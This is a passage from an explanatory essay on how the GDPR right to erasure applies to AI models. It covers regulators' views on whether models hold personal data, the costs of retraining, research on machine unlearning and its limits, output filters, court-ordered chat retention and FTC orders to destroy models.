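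A cloned voice is itself evidence that a model trained on the person's recordings. Training is harder to establish for general speech models that can imitate anyone from a few seconds of audio, because a good imitation of a woman's voice does not show that the model trained on her recordings.

### Is the model itself personal data?

Article 17 can apply to the woman's third request only if the model contains personal data. The EDPB declined in 2024 to give one answer for all models. It considers a model anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that somebody could obtain it by using the model, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore needs tougher testing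 than one that only a company's employees can use.

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), an inference from a model counts against anonymity if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect her rights or interests, and depends on her data rather than on general knowledge. One way to test the last condition is to compare the results with and without her record, which is the same difference that researchers use to define memorisation. A technique for drawing such inferences can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, but it must give enough confidence to act on the result. The EDPB does not count a method as successful if it guesses every employee's salary and gets only one right, and nobody can tell which.

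This test is very hard for a large model to pass. Suppose a provider trains on chats from 100 million people, and for each person there is a one in a million chance that someone could recover a recognisable personal detail from the model. Each person's risk would be negligible, but personal details could still be recovered for about 100 people, so the model would not be anonymous.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the opposite view a few months before the EDPB's opinion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. The software breaks a name such as Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model keeps only numbers that represent how fragments relate to each other. According to the paper, these numbers describe patterns in language rather than a particular person, and a model that produces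 her name composes it afresh. The paper accepts that attacks sometimes make models reproduce training text, but considers that such attacks may take disproportionate effort or break German law, in which case they would not show that a model stores personal data.

If Hamburg is right, Mia Müller can ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot says about her, but cannot demand any change to the model. A business would also not break the law merely by using a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

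The argument from fragments would also exclude digital photos, which are only numbers too, yet nobody doubts that a photo can be personal data. HmbBfDI replies to a similar comparison, with encrypted files, that no key can restore all of a model's training data. That is true, but the law does not require all of it to be recoverable, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly a whole novel from numbers of this kind.

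Hamburg's argument about effort was better, but newer findings weaken it. A well-known study put the cost of an attack on ChatGPT at $200, and Hamburg fairly objects that this leaves out the researchers' expertise, their time, and the nine terabytes of text they needed to check the results. However, the EDPB now says that most documented techniques for re-identifying people need few resources, and it expects AI agents to reduce those needs further. It also warns against assuming that a legal ban stops people if there is evidence that they ignore it.

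Other authorities are closer to the EDPB. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), starts from the fact that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It argues that identifying someone depends on the prompt, so the test for each application is whether anybody is reasonably likely to use a prompt that would identify them. This test suits a company's internal tool, but is harder to apply to a chatbot that receives all kinds of prompts.

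Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty's pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts made the models output them. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but the Munich court rejected the idea that a model no longer contains text once software has turned it into parameters.

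So the experiments count heavily against Hamburg's general claim, but they don't settle whether a model contains anything about a particular woman. Under the EDPB's test, exposing a few people's data is enough to bring the model under the GDPR, but what she can demand still depends on her own data. CNIL recommends that developers keep a set of prompts to check whether a model has retained something about a person. If they find nothing but can't rule it out, they should tell her so. She may then have an honest answer like "possibly", but no right she can enforce in practice.

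### What it costs to start again

A provider can certainly remove the selfies' influence by training a new model from the beginning without them. Meta reported about seven million hours of processor time for the Llama model that had memorised so much Harry Potter. At an assumed $2 an hour, repeating that would cost

$$7{,}000{,}000 \times \$2 = \$14\text{ million}$$

before staff and testing. If Meta did this for one person who left, that person's ten selfies would cost $1.4 million each. If it waited until 1,000 people had asked, the cost would fall to $14,000 a person. CNIL allows this, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, and providers can also require customers to use only regularly updated versions.

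CNIL weighs the cost of erasure against the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure. Cost seems a fair reason not to remove ten selfies lost among millions. It would be a poor excuse if a model output someone's home address, particularly since the company created that cost by choosing to train on private chats.

Developers also replace their models every few months for commercial reasons. Leaving her photos out of the next model costs very little, and the old one will eventually go out of service. This is probably the only retraining most people will get. It works only if the new model is not built on the old one or trained on its outputs, since either may carry over some of what the old one learned.

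Another approach is to train the model in separable parts. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into, say, ten groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If one user leaves, it retrains only the model that saw her data, for about $1.4 million in this example. The saving shrinks quickly as more people leave. If 20 users scattered at random across the groups ask at once, the expected number of models to retrain is

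$$10 \times (1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 8.8$$

Each part also learns from less data, which tends to make the combined model worse.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, applies a similar idea to a large language model. Each organisation trains its own module on its own data, and the operator can later switch that module off without retraining the rest. This suits a publisher or a hospital better than an individual writer, because nobody would build a module for each of a billion users. A headshot service that keeps a separate file of model adjustments for each customer can already delete one customer's file without affecting the others.

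### Unlearning and filters

Because retraining is so expensive, researchers have developed approximate unlearning. The usual method reverses training on the items to be forgotten, adjusting the model's parameters so that it becomes worse at reproducing them. Developers also train the model further on other data to try to preserve its general ability. This may take hours instead of months, but developers can't be sure that the result matches the model they would have had without the data.

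Tests suggest that unlearning often fails to remove the targeted knowledge from a model. In a study presented in 2025, Zhang and colleagues compressed language models after unlearning by rounding their parameters, as developers routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Before compression, models that had kept their general ability retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget; afterwards, they retained 83%. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding mostly reversed it.

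In *MUSE*, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, most of the eight unlearning methods tested stopped models from reciting text they were meant to forget, but only one avoided serious leaks about whether that text had been in the training data. The methods also worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as they would every day for a provider with millions of users. *Finding Dori* (2025), by Kowalczuk and colleagues, found a similar weakness in image models, which could still copy training pictures after developers' tools had apparently disabled the parts responsible.

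Unlearning looks better for voices. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught a speech model to answer with a random voice when asked to imitate someone who had opted out. Measured similarity to the forgotten voices fell by about three-quarters, and the model became only about 3% worse at imitating everyone else. But anyone who opts out must supply recordings so that the model can learn whom not to imitate. Preventing this use of a person's voice is valuable, but it would be odd to call it erasure when the company has to train on the voice to achieve it.

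Cooper and colleagues make a more general objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output, and point out that neither guarantees the other. A model that was never trained on a woman's diary might still reveal her illness based on what her brother wrote, and a model trained only to withhold that information might reveal it when someone rephrases the question. Removal can also create a risk. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found that even when the developer has retrained the model properly, someone who has both the old and new versions can use the differences to recover more of the deleted data, in some cases twice as much.

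A provider could reply that the law does not require perfection, since the EDPB's test for anonymity allows an insignificant risk. Users of a commercial chatbot also cannot compress its parameters or compare old versions, so suppression might meet the legal standard for a closed model if it survives serious testing. Suppression would not meet that standard for a model that people can download, because they can alter it as they like and the developer cannot recall the copies.

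Output filters check a model's answers before the user sees them and leave the model itself unchanged. They are quick to add, and the EDPB lists them among the measures that can reduce risk. They can also block text by mistake. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT's answers broke off whenever the name David Mayer was about to appear, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name in error. A filter on a name affects everyone who shares it. It also requires the company to keep a list of the people who asked to be forgotten. PPC Land reports that CNIL prefers general rules that stop a model from giving out anyone's personal data. Such a rule can catch phone numbers fairly easily, but it would probably miss a sentence about a blue frog that reveals where somebody keeps her key.

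According to the National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB's recent draft guidelines on scraping acknowledge that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn something today. The same limit applies to material that people upload themselves.

### When deleted chats stay on the server

Even a request to delete chats, the simplest of the four, can fail. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats because the New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright lawsuits. The order covered free and paid personal accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts ruled out retention. OpenAI objected that keeping the chats broke its promises to users, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

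OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but it had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered it to hand over about 20 million logs with identifying details removed. As the consultancy blog Cyberwerksuite points out, the order concerned stored logs and is not evidence that the model's parameters contain them. The GDPR would not necessarily have prevented a similar order in Europe, because Article 17 makes an exception for data needed for legal claims. The surest protection was to have no chats stored on the server, but ordinary users could not arrange that.

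Companies may also keep chats for a long time because the user allowed training. Anthropic can keep them for five years, so if it started a new training run every four months, a chat could be available for fifteen runs. Under the terms it announced in 2025, a user who later turns training off also withdraws her stored chats from future runs, but not from runs already under way or from finished models. This is more generous than OpenAI's opt-out, which covers only new conversations.

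Independent checks of deletion are rare. In 2025, European regulators examined how organisations of all kinds handled erasure requests and found recurring weaknesses, including unclear procedures and trouble with backups and anonymisation, according to Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026). The review was not about AI, but if companies struggle to delete records from ordinary databases, their assurances about models deserve some suspicion. The tests of chatbot memory in *FORGETMENOT* showed that personal details can survive deletion, but they covered only what a service stores about a user. Outsiders have no comparable way to check what a shared model has learned.

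### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can order a company to destroy a whole model, which avoids having to find one person's data in it. The FTC did this to Everalbum over its face recognition technology. In 2022 it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any algorithms built with data from Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected information from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it made Ring delete models and other products derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

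These orders address the company's incentive as well as the data, because a company that only had to delete the photos could keep the model, the most valuable thing it had made from them. But deleting the model takes it away from everyone who uses it, including people who were happy to contribute, so the remedy is easiest to justify when the model is small or most of its data was obtained wrongly. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found no FTC action of this kind against a large language model developer. A regulator would find it hard to order the destruction of a model that hundreds of millions of people rely on, which gives the largest developers a protection that Everalbum did not have.

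European regulators have the same power in principle, but they must consider whether a milder measure such as retraining would be enough. The EDPB adds that if a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. This gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, so regulators have a strong reason to demand the test results behind that claim.

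Keeping data out of training is much easier than removing it from a trained model. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train on private messages that their AI agents could reach, such as emails. Those messages will therefore not have to be removed from a model later. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) describes such training as a serious intrusion on users and non-users alike that does not comply with the GDPR. The companies' commitments cover private communications but not everything that people type into a chatbot, and for the rest the regulator reminds people to use the opt-out.
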